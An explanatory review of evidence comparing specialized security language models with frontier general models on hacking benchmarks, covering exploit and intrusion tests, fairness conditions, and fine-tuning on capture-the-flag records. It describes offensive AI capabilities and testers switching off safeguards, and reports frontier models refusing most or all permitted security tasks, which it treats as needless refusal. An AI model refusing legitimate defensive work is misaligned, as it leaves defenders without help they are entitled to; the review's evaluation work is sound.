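# Specialized security models versus frontier general models: the head-to-head evidence

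## What is compared, and what makes a comparison fair

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can do some computer security work. They can find security flaws in source code, write exploits, the programs that take advantage of those flaws, and, given a command line, move from machine to machine inside a network. These skills are useful to both attackers and defenders, and since 2023 developers have pursued them in two ways. Some give an existing model, the base model, extra training on security material or tasks to produce a specialized security model, or specialist. Others rely on a frontier general model, one of the most capable models of its date, trained for all kinds of work. Researchers and companies have tested the two against each other to learn which does security work better and whether a specialist keeps its lead when the next general model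 is released.

Comparisons of OpenAI's security models with its general models give conflicting results. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a security version of its general model GPT-6 Astra. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber had a recall (the share of existing flaws found) of 40.3% on a test of probing websites, against 32% for Astra. Three months earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it was based on, on an internal test of finding flaws in a body of code and writing them up. In *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, OpenAI attributed the lower score to reports that were sometimes shorter and less detailed. If that is right, the quality of the write-ups determined which model scored higher, and the result shows little about their skill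 at breaking software.

### Four meanings of "specialized"

Developers make most specialized models by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For each example, the developer measures how far the model's output is from the desired one and slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to narrow the gap, repeating this many times. What the model gains depends on the examples, which differ greatly among products called "specialized".

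The simplest specialized security model is a small model fine-tuned on security text, such as advisories, descriptions of known flaws, and question-answer pairs. This text gives the model facts and vocabulary that help it answer written questions, but little practice at operating a computer.

Other teams start from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and fine-tune it on records of solved hacking tasks. Each record contains the solver's commands and the machine's output in order, so the model learns to produce a sensible next command. The source of the records matters for later testing, because a record of a solved competition puzzle contains its answer.

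A cyber variant is a laboratory's security version of its general model, offered to vetted users. It usually differs from the general model in how often it refuses requests as well as in skill. General models often refuse security work because the same request can come from an attacker or a defender. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates across the frontier models when GPT-5.6-Cyber appeared. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak securing the world*, the first preview of an earlier variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was mainly meant to reduce needless refusals, and only a later update aimed to improve skill. A cyber variant can therefore outperform the general model by a wide margin without being any more skilled at security.

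Finally, a company can leave the general model unchanged and build security software around it. The result is a specialized system, not a specialized model, though advertising tends to blur the distinction. In an agent, the software sends the model a description of the task, and the model replies with a command. The software runs the command in an isolated environment and returns the output to the model, which issues another command. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. The scaffold is everything in that loop apart from the model: the tools, the instructions, the memory and any checking steps.

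Scaffolds can be simple. *Benchmarking LLMs for cybersecurity* (2026), by Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, gives the model a task list, a command line and a tool that checks answers. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of what security agents achieve for a given amount of money, used a command line, Python and a submission tool, and its scaffold condensed the conversation whenever it reached 90% of the text the model can take in at once. A more elaborate scaffold might run several agents in parallel or have one model check another's findings. When such a system outperforms a chatbot without a scaffold, the scaffold may be the reason, and its owner can put a newer general model inside it as soon as one is released.

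### Finding, exploiting, intruding

Security tests set three kinds of task. The first is finding a flaw in code or a running product, with no hint of where it is. Much of the difficulty is in searching and in not flagging harmless code. The false positive rate measures how often a model makes that last mistake, as the share of harmless samples it wrongly calls vulnerable. The second task is exploiting a known flaw, where the tester gives the model the flaw and the model has to use it to take control of the program. The third is intruding into a network, which requires a chain of smaller successes across many machines and a plan that still works after setbacks. A model that is good at one task may not be good at another, and a specialist may have been trained on only one.

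Many agent tests borrow from capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, in which players solve a hacking puzzle and prove it by recovering a hidden string, the flag. NYU CTF Bench, which Shao and colleagues published in 2024, is an open collection of such puzzles for agents with tools. Cybench, from the same year, contains 39 tasks from four competitions, covering cryptography, websites, forensics, exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). An automatic check compares the submitted string with the flag and gives no credit for coming close. The puzzles combine finding flaws with exploiting them, but each is small and has a solution that its author put there.

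CyberGym tests agents on real software, with 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 projects, according to Kummer's *ExploitBench*, which explains a research paper of the same name to risk managers. The agent has to produce an input that reproduces the flaw, and success usually means that the program crashes. This tests understanding of a flaw that somebody else has already found, so a high CyberGym score is weaker evidence of an ability to find new flaws than it seems. A crash is also not an exploit, because making a program do what an attacker wants is much harder than making it fail.

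*ExploitGym* (2026) tests whether an agent can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Its 898 tasks come from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The agent starts with the vulnerable code, a description of the flaw and an input that already triggers it. Each task is scored pass or fail, and the agent passes only if it gets the system to execute code with privileges that the system should have denied.

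*ExploitBench* (May 2026), the paper by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley that Kummer describes, divides the same process into stages. It takes 41 known V8 flaws and awards up to 16 flags on each, in five tiers. An agent first reaches the faulty code, then triggers the fault, gains limited control inside the engine's sandbox (the barrier that confines damage), extends that control beyond the sandbox, and finally runs code of its own choosing. The grading software runs whatever the agent submits and observes the effect, so the agent's own claims of success don't count. Partial scores show where a model stalls. By September 2026 one general model had reached the maximum score, with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reporting 100%. Penligent, a security vendor that relayed OpenAI's figures, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 78.5%. Because Astra already has the maximum score, the test cannot show whether additional training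 has improved a variant of it.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark from a company that specialises in AI security, comes closest to the open-ended work of a researcher. Its targets are phones, databases, hosted services and networks with their normal defences in place. Irregular plants no flaws and gives the model only a goal and a starting point. To succeed, the model may have to discover an unknown flaw or exploit a known one in a realistic setting. According to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026), Irregular also leaves tripwires in the target, such as a uniquely named app on a phone. If that name appears in the reasoning of a model that should be confined to the browser, the model has seen something off-limits and earns partial credit.

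Without an answer key, nobody knows how hard a task is. Irregular labels the tasks Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite beforehand, based on factors such as the strength of the defences and how many people have already searched the target. Results have not followed the labels closely. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 tasks and Astra solved 86, but Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard tasks (14%, 15% and 17%), and Astra did better on Hard tasks (39%) than on Medium ones (30%). Neither solved an Elite task. The totals are a sound way to compare two models on the same tasks, but the labels are a less reliable guide to how hard a task either model can solve.

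The most detailed intrusion tests come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the hacking skills of frontier models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two sets of tests. One set, the narrow tasks, measures single skills. It has 70 tasks at four levels: 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners, and 8 for experts. AISI reports the average success rate over five attempts at each task, with at most 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

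The other set consists of cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must carry out a many-step intrusion. "The Last Ones" imitates an attack on a company in 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and its score is the average number of steps completed. The network has no defenders who respond and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI cautions that when a model stalls on a range, it is unclear whether it lacked the security skill for that step or the general ability to keep a long plan going. This matters for specialists because extra training on security tasks may do little for the general ability. The range has also become less demanding for the best models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as a small, weakly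 defended network and reports that the two Astra models solved a much harder one in every run they completed.

### Five conditions of a fair test

A score from any of these tests supports a claim about specialists only if the comparison meets five conditions. Both models must have the same scaffold, and the same budget and number of attempts. The comparator (the model the specialist is measured against) must have been current when the result came out. The testers must have counted refusals separately from failures, and neither model's training data can have included the tasks. Few comparisons meet all five conditions, and missing any one can change which model wins.

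Hack The Box gave every model in its test the same scaffold, with identical agent code, tools and instructions. Each model made ten attempts at each of ten website challenges, with a limit of 100 turns of the loop per attempt. But a shared scaffold can still favor some models over others. Lee and Brumley ran their models in one standard scaffold and then again with coaching, meaning feedback during the run. Under the standard conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, reached the third tier of ExploitBench on 16 flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 13. With coaching, GPT-5.5 rose to 22 and Gemini fell to 8. Kummer notes that part of that fall was technical, because connection failures ended about three times as many Gemini runs early. GPT-5.5 also improved, to 20, in OpenAI's own command-line program, at about a fifth of the cost per run. The best practice is to report results for each model in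 both a common scaffold and the best scaffold available for that model. A comparison in a common scaffold is still unfair if a team has spent months fitting that scaffold to its own specialist model and only an afternoon running a general model in it.

Evaluations define equal budgets in different units. AISI caps tokens, ExploitBench caps turns (300 per run), and *Beyond Success Rate* caps dollars. Lee and Brumley chose turns for ExploitBench because the models they tested differed about threefold in tokens per turn. Equal token budgets can also differ greatly in price. A range run of 100 million tokens cost AISI's testers roughly $85 at list prices with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. The size of the cap matters too, because a tight cap favours models that work quickly. On Cybench, the cheaper DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1%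 of tasks with up to $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with up to $2.10, whereas GPT-5.5 solved most of its successful tasks within the lower cap.

Changing only the number of attempts can reverse a ranking of models. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, it solves the task at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its expected pass@k is the average of that probability over all tasks. For example, on a hypothetical set of ten tasks, model A always solves five and never solves the other five, while model B has a 30% chance of solving each task on each attempt. Model A leads on expected pass@1, 50% to 30%, but model B leads on expected pass@5, about 83% to 50%.

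| Attempts per task (k) | Steady model, pass@k | Erratic model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | 51% |
| 3 | 50% | 66% |
| 10 | 50% | 97% |

The steady model wins clearly on one attempt and loses just as clearly on three, though neither model has changed. Both results are legitimate. Pass@3 matters to someone who can easily retry, because a captured flag proves that the attempt succeeded, while pass@1 matters to a software maintainer who has to read every report of a supposed flaw. But comparing one paper's pass@3 for a specialist with another paper's pass@1 for a general model is not fair. Papers also count attempts differently. *Beyond Success Rate* runs each Cybench task three times and averages the results, which estimates pass@1, but the agent may submit up to three answers within each run. The ExploitBench counts above are the best of three runs.

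The age of the comparator needs equal scrutiny because general models improve quickly. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, got about as far on the ranges as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. If a team had fine-tuned GLM-5.2 for security that June and announced that it matched Opus 4.5, the fine-tuning might have contributed nothing. A fair comparison therefore includes the base model, to show what the extra training added, and the strongest general model available on the day of publication, to show whether users have any reason to choose the specialist.

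Refusals distort scores more than any other factor in 2026. *Beyond Success Rate* scores refusals as failures but also reports how many there were. On Cybench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4%, behind its smaller siblings Terra (65.8%) and Luna (79.5%), because it refused 106 of its 117 runs. It succeeded in the other 11. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 and scored zero. Someone who saw only the success rates would conclude that two of the strongest models of the summer could barely hack and that almost any specialist would beat them.

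Dropping the refused runs does not fully remove the distortion, because a model may refuse the tasks it would be most likely to fail, so 11 successes out of 11 does not prove that it can do every task. It is better to compare both models on the tasks that both attempted. OpenAI did something close to this for GPT-6 Cyber. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most security tasks, even counting only the tasks that Astra had not refused. Testers with special access can also have the safeguards switched off, as AISI did for the Astra models. Their results then describe the model's skill, but not what an ordinary customer can get from it.

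Training data is the hardest condition for outsiders to check. Models learn from public text, which includes solutions to old competition puzzles and discussions of known flaws. CyberGym, ExploitGym and ExploitBench all consist of known flaws, so memory may help on any of them. *Beyond Success Rate* tested for this with a public set of questions about security logs from 2017. Some models still answered a substantial share correctly without tools or access to the logs. Lee and Brumley generate new random values for every run, so a model can't succeed by repeating a memorised answer, but it could still use its memory of how someone exploited the same flaw. The risk is greater for specialist models, because their makers look for training material in the same competitions and flaw databases that supply the tests.

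FrontierCyber avoids published answers by using live targets, and it ties each evaluation to a dated snapshot of tasks, software versions and scoring rules. That keeps two models comparable if Irregular tests them at about the same time. But Help Net Security points out that the flaws do not stay secret. If a specialist is tested on the same snapshot six months after the general model, it may have trained on public accounts of flaws that were unknown at the time of the first test.

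## 2023 to 2025: small security models against GPT-4 and its successors

The early comparisons of specialized security models with general models did not meet these conditions, and most did not test hacking. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Over the next two and a half years, most of the specialized models compared with it and its successors were small, with 4 to 20 billion parameters, and their developers evaluated them mainly with written tests of security knowledge.

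Two of those tests come up repeatedly, and both belong to CTIBench, which Alam and colleagues published in 2024. CTIBench is a benchmark on threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods). CTI-MCQ consists of multiple-choice questions about attack techniques, hacker groups, and ways to detect or block attacks. In CTI-RCM (root cause mapping), the model reads the public record of a known flaw and related bug reports, then names the type of weakness behind the flaw from a standard catalogue. The model does not find flaws itself or run any programs in this test.

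### CIPHER: advice scored by another model

*CIPHER* (Pratama, Suryanto and colleagues, 2024) went a little beyond knowledge questions with a chatbot for beginners in penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The chatbot is based on Mistral 7B, an open-weight general model with 7 billion parameters. Its training material included write-ups of more than 300 practice machines from Hack The Box. GPT-4 Turbo turned the write-ups into conversations in which a novice reports a finding and asks what to do next, and an expert explains.

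Pratama and colleagues found the usual question-and-answer tests too far from practice, so they made their own. A general model breaks a write-up of an unfamiliar machine into steps, each with a finding, an action, the reasoning and the result. The test turns these steps into questions, and another language model scores the tested model's advice. CIPHER had the best overall score, ahead of Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B Chat, general models with about ten times as many parameters, and did particularly well on the hardest machines. They concluded that general models were not yet good enough to guide people through a penetration test.

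The test favoured CIPHER because the questions had much the same form as its training conversations. Nobody ran the advice on a computer, and a judge comparing answers with a write-up may mark down a different route that would have worked or reward a command that would have failed. The claim of superiority covers open-weight models but not GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the training conversations. The result is evidence that a small model can learn to give expert-sounding advice, but the conclusion about general models is out of date. The best general models now carry out long intrusions on their own in AISI's simulated networks.

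### Hackphyr: a specialist that had to act

*Hackphyr* (Rigaki, Catania and Garcia, 2024) tested whether a small specialized model could control an attacker in a simulated network called NetSecGame. The model, also called Hackphyr, is a version of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 1,641 questions and answers using a single graphics card.

The attacker begins with one machine inside the network and has to send a particular piece of data to a machine on the internet. On each of up to 100 turns, the model reads a list of the networks, computers, services and data discovered so far and picks one of five actions: scan a network, list a computer's services, exploit a service, search a computer for data, or send data out. The tests use three networks of increasing size, on which the task takes at least five, five and eight actions. In half of the tests,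 a simulated defender ends the run if it detects too many repeated or consecutive actions of certain kinds. The addresses change on every run, so the language models can't succeed by memorising them.

The table shows the share of runs that each agent won.

| Agent | Small | Full | Three subnets | Small, defended | Full, defended | Three subnets, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 82% | 83% | 53% | 36% |
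| Hackphyr | 94% | 89% | 50% | 60% | 44% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 30% | 10% | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| Zephyr-7B (base model) | 30% | 24% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Random moves | 41% | 31% | 5% | 4% | 3% | 0% |
| Q-learning | 67% | 59% | 0% | 78% | 71% | 0% |

Hackphyr, a fine-tuned version of Zephyr, did far better than the base model and beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in every scenario. Rigaki and colleagues describe its performance as comparable with GPT-4's. That is fair for the two smaller networks without a defender, but on the largest network GPT-4 won 82% of runs and Hackphyr won 50%. GPT-4's exact figures on that network are also uncertain. The stated design was 150 runs per model, but 82.35% and 36.36% don't correspond to whole numbers of wins out of 150, so GPT-4 probably had fewer runs.

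These experiments used a simple setting in which exploiting a service was a single move and every action succeeded, so agents only had to choose their moves in a sensible order. An agent that moved at random won 41% of runs on the smallest network, more than the untrained Zephyr. Q-learning, an old trial-and-error method that uses no language model, beat GPT-4 on the full network with a defender, but it had trained for 50,000 runs on fixed addresses and never won on the largest network.

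*Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026), a study of small models that issue real commands, points out that a simulator hides some of the ways such agents fail. A real tool may reject an option or a badly formed command, or stop to prompt for input. NetSecGame also rejects badly formed actions, but its five actions have no tool options to get wrong and never prompt for input. Its largest network takes at least eight moves, whereas AISI's "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, each requiring the agent to operate real software.

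Publications have also kept repeating the claim of parity after newer models replaced GPT-4, which was already 18 months old when the Hackphyr paper appeared in September 2024. In October 2025, Stratosphere IPS's *AI Attackers in Your Pocket* (2025), a summary from the team's own project, still cited Hackphyr as proof that a model running locally could perform well. *Tiny Enough to Break In* describes it, two years after the original test, as comparable with much larger commercial models, without naming any. A reader in 2026 could easily assume this means current models. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that a small model fine-tuned for one simple game came fairly close to GPT-4 at that game.

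### Sec-Gemini v1 and Foundation-Sec-8B

In April 2025, Burzstein and Tishchenko reported in *Google announces Sec-Gemini v1, a new experimental cybersecurity model* that Sec-Gemini v1 led every other model they tested by at least 11% on CTI-MCQ and at least 10.5% on CTI-RCM. Google did not disclose the model's size. Sec-Gemini v1 combines Gemini, Google's general model, with security tools and frequently updated data, including Google's own threat intelligence and a database of flaws in open-source software.

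Burzstein and Tishchenko credit the lead to this data. If they are right, the comparison shows little about security training, because Sec-Gemini had a reference library and the other models answered from memory. Testing Gemini, or a rival general model, with access to the same library would settle the matter. Sec-Gemini's lead was still an advantage for an analyst who needed to know about a new hacker group that week, because no model can recall events from after its training.

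Foundation-Sec-8B, from Cisco's Foundation AI team, took the opposite approach and put the knowledge into the model. The team continued training Llama 3.1 8B, a general open-weight model, on a large collection of security text, and then produced a chat version. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon et al., 2026) reports that the chat version was competitive with models such as GPT-4o mini, the smaller, cheaper relative of GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini was a reasonable target for a model of this size, but it was not a frontier model.

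Levi's team also ran the chat version of Foundation-Sec through nine written security tests. It scored 63.2% on CTI-MCQ, 68.0% on CTI-RCM and 64.7% on average. Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size with no extra security training, scored 63.1%, 63.3% and 65.9%. Foundation-Sec led by almost five points at classifying flaws (CTI-RCM) but was slightly behind overall. Levi's team was testing a rival to its own product, and it ran Qwen3 with step-by-step reasoning switched on. Even so, the result suggests that the benefit of security text can fade quickly. Llama 3.1 dates from July 2024 and Qwen3 from April 2025, and in those nine months general training had made up most of the difference.

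### CyberPal 2.0 and the missing GPT-5

Levi and colleagues at IBM first described CyberPal 2.0 in October 2025. The 4, 8 and 14 billion parameter versions start from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and the 20 billion version starts from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The training data began as about 400,000 questions and answers from public security sources. A larger model then looked up documents and used them to rewrite the answers as step-by-step explanations, in formats that security experts had approved.

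The 20B model ranked first on CTI-RCM, ahead of GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and Sec-Gemini v1, and second on CTI-MCQ, behind Sec-Gemini v1. Levi's team says this performance matches or surpasses that of frontier models at a fraction of their size.

Every closed model in that list was available by April 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, two months before the CyberPal paper, but Levi and colleagues report no score for it. Cost explains part of this omission. They say that evaluation is expensive and that they followed Google's procedure for Sec-Gemini. They did have access to o3, released in April 2025 and newer than the OpenAI models they tested (GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini). They left it out of the CTIBench comparison but used it to judge answers to open-ended questions in a separate test, after checking that its preferences usually agreed with those of human experts. The version of the paper for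 the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, almost a year after GPT-5's release, kept the same comparators.

The missing score doesn't affect the gains over the base models, which Levi's team measured by testing each specialist alongside the ordinary chat version of its base model. But a comparison with o1 can't show whether a user in October 2025 would have done better with CyberPal than with a frontier model. GPT-5 might have scored higher or lower than CyberPal on CTI-RCM.

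Comparing the 20B model with its base also shows where the training helped. The gpt-oss-120b column gives the scores of a larger general model from the same family.

| Test | gpt-oss-20b | CyberPal 2.0 20B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying flaws (CTI-RCM) | 69.0% | 87.4% | 80.0% |
| Threat intelligence questions (CTI-MCQ) | 64.6% | 75.7% | 69.4% |
| Links between catalogue entries | 65.4% | 87.7% | 70.6% |
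| Threat questions with misleading options | 61.8% | 84.9% | 72.8% |
| General security knowledge (CyberMetric) | 90.2% | 89.1% | 92.6% |
| Consequences of a weakness | 71.9% | 70.8% | 65.9% |
| Average of all nine tests | 70.9% | 80.3% | 74.2% |

Training produced large gains on questions that resemble the training material, because both drew on the same public catalogues of flaws and attack techniques. The two biggest gains were on tests that Levi's team had designed in earlier work. Training did not improve scores on CyberMetric, a set of 2,000 general security questions. DeepSeek V3, a general model from late 2024, beat the 14B CyberPal on CyberMetric and on practice questions for a professional security exam.

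The 20B model's first place on CTI-RCM is also uncertain. The paper's main results put it at 87.4%, but a later table on the effect of looking up documents puts it at 84.7%, which is below its 8B and 14B siblings, both at about 86%. To avoid contamination, Levi and colleagues left the CTIBench scores of a rival specialist, Primus-Reasoning, out of their comparison because its makers had derived its training data from CTIBench.

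The CyberPal appendix also reports results on CyberSOCEval, which asks questions about full-length threat reports and counts an answer only if the model selects every correct option and no others. GPT-4o, a general model from May 2024, scored 53.6%. CyberPal 14B, which does very well on short questions, scored 45.1%, and its base model scored 43.5%. The comparison does not include the 20B model.

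### Why knowledge scores say little about exploitation

A multiple-choice question has one step and lists the right answer among the options, whereas an agent carrying out an exploit or an intrusion has to complete many steps. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes eight steps in 43% of attempts (0.9⁸) and 32 steps in 3% (0.9³²). Real agents can recover, so their success depends heavily on noticing that a command has failed and trying something else, which written tests don't measure.

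CTI-RCM is further from exploitation than it sounds. The model has to name the type of weakness in a written description, which is useful to a team sorting through hundreds of reports. It does not have to find the faulty line of code or make the program misbehave. Rigaki and colleagues similarly objected to earlier studies that gave language models security certification exams, because good results there do not necessarily carry over to realistic penetration testing.

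None of these comparisons measured security knowledge and real exploitation on the same models. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Rigaki's team trained versions of Hackphyr on only part of its data. One version, trained only to answer questions about the state of the network and to write valid actions, made fewer invalid moves than Zephyr without this training (18% of moves, down from 44%). But it won none of its 150 runs on the full network, where Zephyr had won 24%. Another version, trained on the questions about the network plus 113 examples of good moves, won 85%. Those examples came from GPT-4's own games on the smallest network, so Hackphyr's skill at acting came largely from the general model it was competing with.

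CyberPal is a second case, in which the practical skill is writing safe code. Training raised the 14B model's average on the nine written tests from 69.6% to 81.8%. But its average pass rate on two tests of avoiding insecure programming habits fell from 76.0% to 69.8%, and the other three model sizes also got worse. Levi and colleagues point out that the general versions had received extra training in giving safe answers, which CyberPal's starting models lacked. That may well account for the drop, but the results still show that a model can learn a lot about software weaknesses and write less secure code.

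Practical obstacles also kept specialized models out of tests that required them to act. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), a review of research on hacking agents, reports that the studies it covered did not use specialized security models. Most of these models were unpublished, and the published ones lacked features such as tool calling, which lets a model issue commands that other software can run. Researchers building hacking agents therefore used general models, and until mid-2025 the specialized models' scores came almost entirely from exams.

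## 2025 and 2026: open models trained on hacking competitions

Hackphyr learned from examples of good moves in a simple simulator. In 2025 developers applied the same idea to real command lines, training open-weight models on records of agents solving capture-the-flag puzzles. A team from Amazon and Monash University published two such projects that August. The same month, OpenAI reported that before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, it had trained a copy to hack as well as possible. Alias Robotics, a Spanish company, released a series of security models and tested them on similar puzzles. The reported gains range from large to barely measurable, and much of the difference seems to depend on how capable the base model was.

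### Practice material from old competitions

A model that learns from examples needs records of successful attempts, but hacking competitions leave few behind. Organisers usually shut down the vulnerable machines after the event, so nobody can go back and log a session. Only the write-ups remain, in which players explain how they solved a puzzle.

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned these accounts into practice sessions without running any of the puzzles. The team gathered 6,188 write-ups covering 4,610 puzzles from 543 competitions and used two copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight general model, to simulate the sessions. One copy played the competitor and saw only the puzzle. The other had the write-up and played the computer, making up a plausible response to each command. It could also give a small hint when the competitor went astray. The team kept sessions that ended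 with the right flag and dropped the longest ones, which left 9,464 records.

The invented responses are a weakness, because a real machine might have behaved differently. A follow-up, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used real machines instead. The team took 658 puzzles from a teaching archive at Arizona State University and had a language model write the set-up files needed to run each vulnerable program. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, another open-weight general model, then attempted the puzzles, with a write-up as a hint where the team had found one. Together they solved 274, and the team kept at most two successful sessions per puzzle, 486 in all.

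In both projects, then, the examples came from general models, as Hackphyr's had come from GPT-4.

### What the training added

Both projects fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 in three sizes. Zhuo's team tested every model on the same 323 puzzles: 91 at high-school level from InterCode-CTF, 192 at university level from NYU CTF Bench, and 40 at professional level from Cybench. All models used the same scaffold with a limit of 40 turns, and the scores are pass@1. The team excluded write-ups from the competitions that supplied the tests and removed overlapping puzzles from the training set. Qwen3's original training data may still have included some solutions, but that would help the original and fine-tuned versions alike.

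The table shows the share of all 323 puzzles that each version solved.

| Size of Qwen3 | Untrained | After CTF-Dojo (486 records) | After Cyber-Zero (9,464 records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| 14 billion | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| 32 billion | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

The 11.4-point gain that Zhuo and colleagues highlight for Cyber-Zero comes from the 32B model, the largest of the three. That model solved 71 puzzles before security training and 108 after, so the base model already reached about two thirds of the final score. Training accounts for most of the result on the harder university and professional puzzles, where the model solved only 11 of 232 before training and 33 after.

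Larger models still scored higher after training on the Cyber-Zero records, and Zhuo's team concluded that the capacity of the underlying model remains a strong predictor of success. The trained 8B model scored about the same as the untrained 32B one, so training helped it about as much as a fourfold increase in size would have. The gain from training also depended on the base model. With CTF-Dojo's small set of records, the 8B and 14B models each gained 5.6 points and the 32B model gained 9.9. At 32B, Qwen2.5, an older general model from the same company as Qwen3, started slightly ahead of Qwen3 but gained only 4.6 points from the Cyber-Zero records.

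Some of the improvement probably has little to do with security. The training records followed the format of the scaffold used in the tests, so the trained models had practised with its interface and commands. One small model fine-tuned for coding solved nothing before the training because it could not follow the scaffold's instructions. Afterwards it solved 46% of the high-school puzzles. Zhuo's team reported that the Cyber-Zero models were better at reading cluttered output and making progress without getting stuck, which are skills that an agent also needs to repair software or administer a server.

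The team also repeated the tests with up to five attempts per puzzle. On the university puzzles, the 14B model's pass@1 was 7.7%, against 2.0% for its base model, and it stayed ahead at every number of attempts. In another experiment, the team trained on fewer puzzles. With a tenth of them, the 14B model scored 58.2% on the high-school set, slightly below its base model's 60.4%. It reached 73.6% only when trained on the full variety of puzzles.

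### Level with which closed models?

Zhuo and colleagues say that the 32B Cyber-Zero model matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's general model, and that the CTF-Dojo model begins to rival it. Overall, Cyber-Zero scores 33.4% and CTF-Dojo 31.9%, against 37.2% for Claude. These averages hide an important difference because most of the better models solve about 80% of the easy high-school puzzles. The next table converts their percentages into numbers of puzzles and separates the easy set from the two harder ones.

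| Model | High-school puzzles solved (of 91) | Harder puzzles solved (of 232) | All (of 323) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 60 | 11 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75 | 23 | 98 |
| CTF-Dojo 32B | 76 | 27 | 103 |
| Cyber-Zero 32B | 75 | 33 | 108 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74 | 34 | 108 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78 | 42 | 120 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79 | 47 | 126 |

The specialists had caught up with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the high-school set, but on the harder puzzles Claude solved 42, Cyber-Zero 33 and CTF-Dojo 27. Each model had a single attempt per puzzle, so the overall gap of 12 puzzles between Claude and Cyber-Zero could easily be chance. Cyber-Zero's gain of 37 puzzles over its base model is about three times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

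Both specialists beat the far larger open-weight general models Kimi K2 (25.1%) and Qwen3-Coder (24.5%). Cyber-Zero also beat DeepSeek-V3, the model that wrote Cyber-Zero's training records. A model trained only on another model's successes can succeed more often than that model does. But DeepSeek-V3 still did better on Cybench, the hardest of the three collections, where it solved 11 puzzles and each specialist solved 7.

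The papers compared their models with older closed models. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet they tested came out in October 2024, ten months before the papers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and Zhuo's team reports a score of 43.3% for it in the Cyber-Zero paper and 39.0% in the CTF-Dojo paper. The CTF-Dojo comparison has no scores for OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which had come out in April and May. The trained Qwen3 models thus scored close to a general model that Anthropic had already replaced twice. They were also much cheaper to run, and anyone with suitable hardware could run them privately. Both specialists scored 17.5% on Cybench, and cheap general models have since passed 80% on it under different test conditions.

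### The Alias models and their undisclosed bases

Alias Robotics has released four security models since May 2025: alias0, alias1, alias2 and the smaller alias2-mini. In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the company, ran them on 33 Cybench tasks. Each model had three attempts per task, up to 300 turns per attempt, and up to 245 minutes and $40 per task. Alias0 solved 6 tasks, alias1 solved 14 and alias2 solved 25.

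Taken alone, these scores suggest very fast progress in security training. The paper's appendix lists scores for 17 general models under the same limits, so each Alias model can be compared with the best general model that was already available.

| Alias model | Release | Tasks solved (of 33) | Best general model released by then | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias0 | May 2025 | 6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 |
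| alias1 | October 2025 | 14 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 |
| alias2 | January 2026 | 25 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 |
| alias2-mini | March 2026 | 16 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 |

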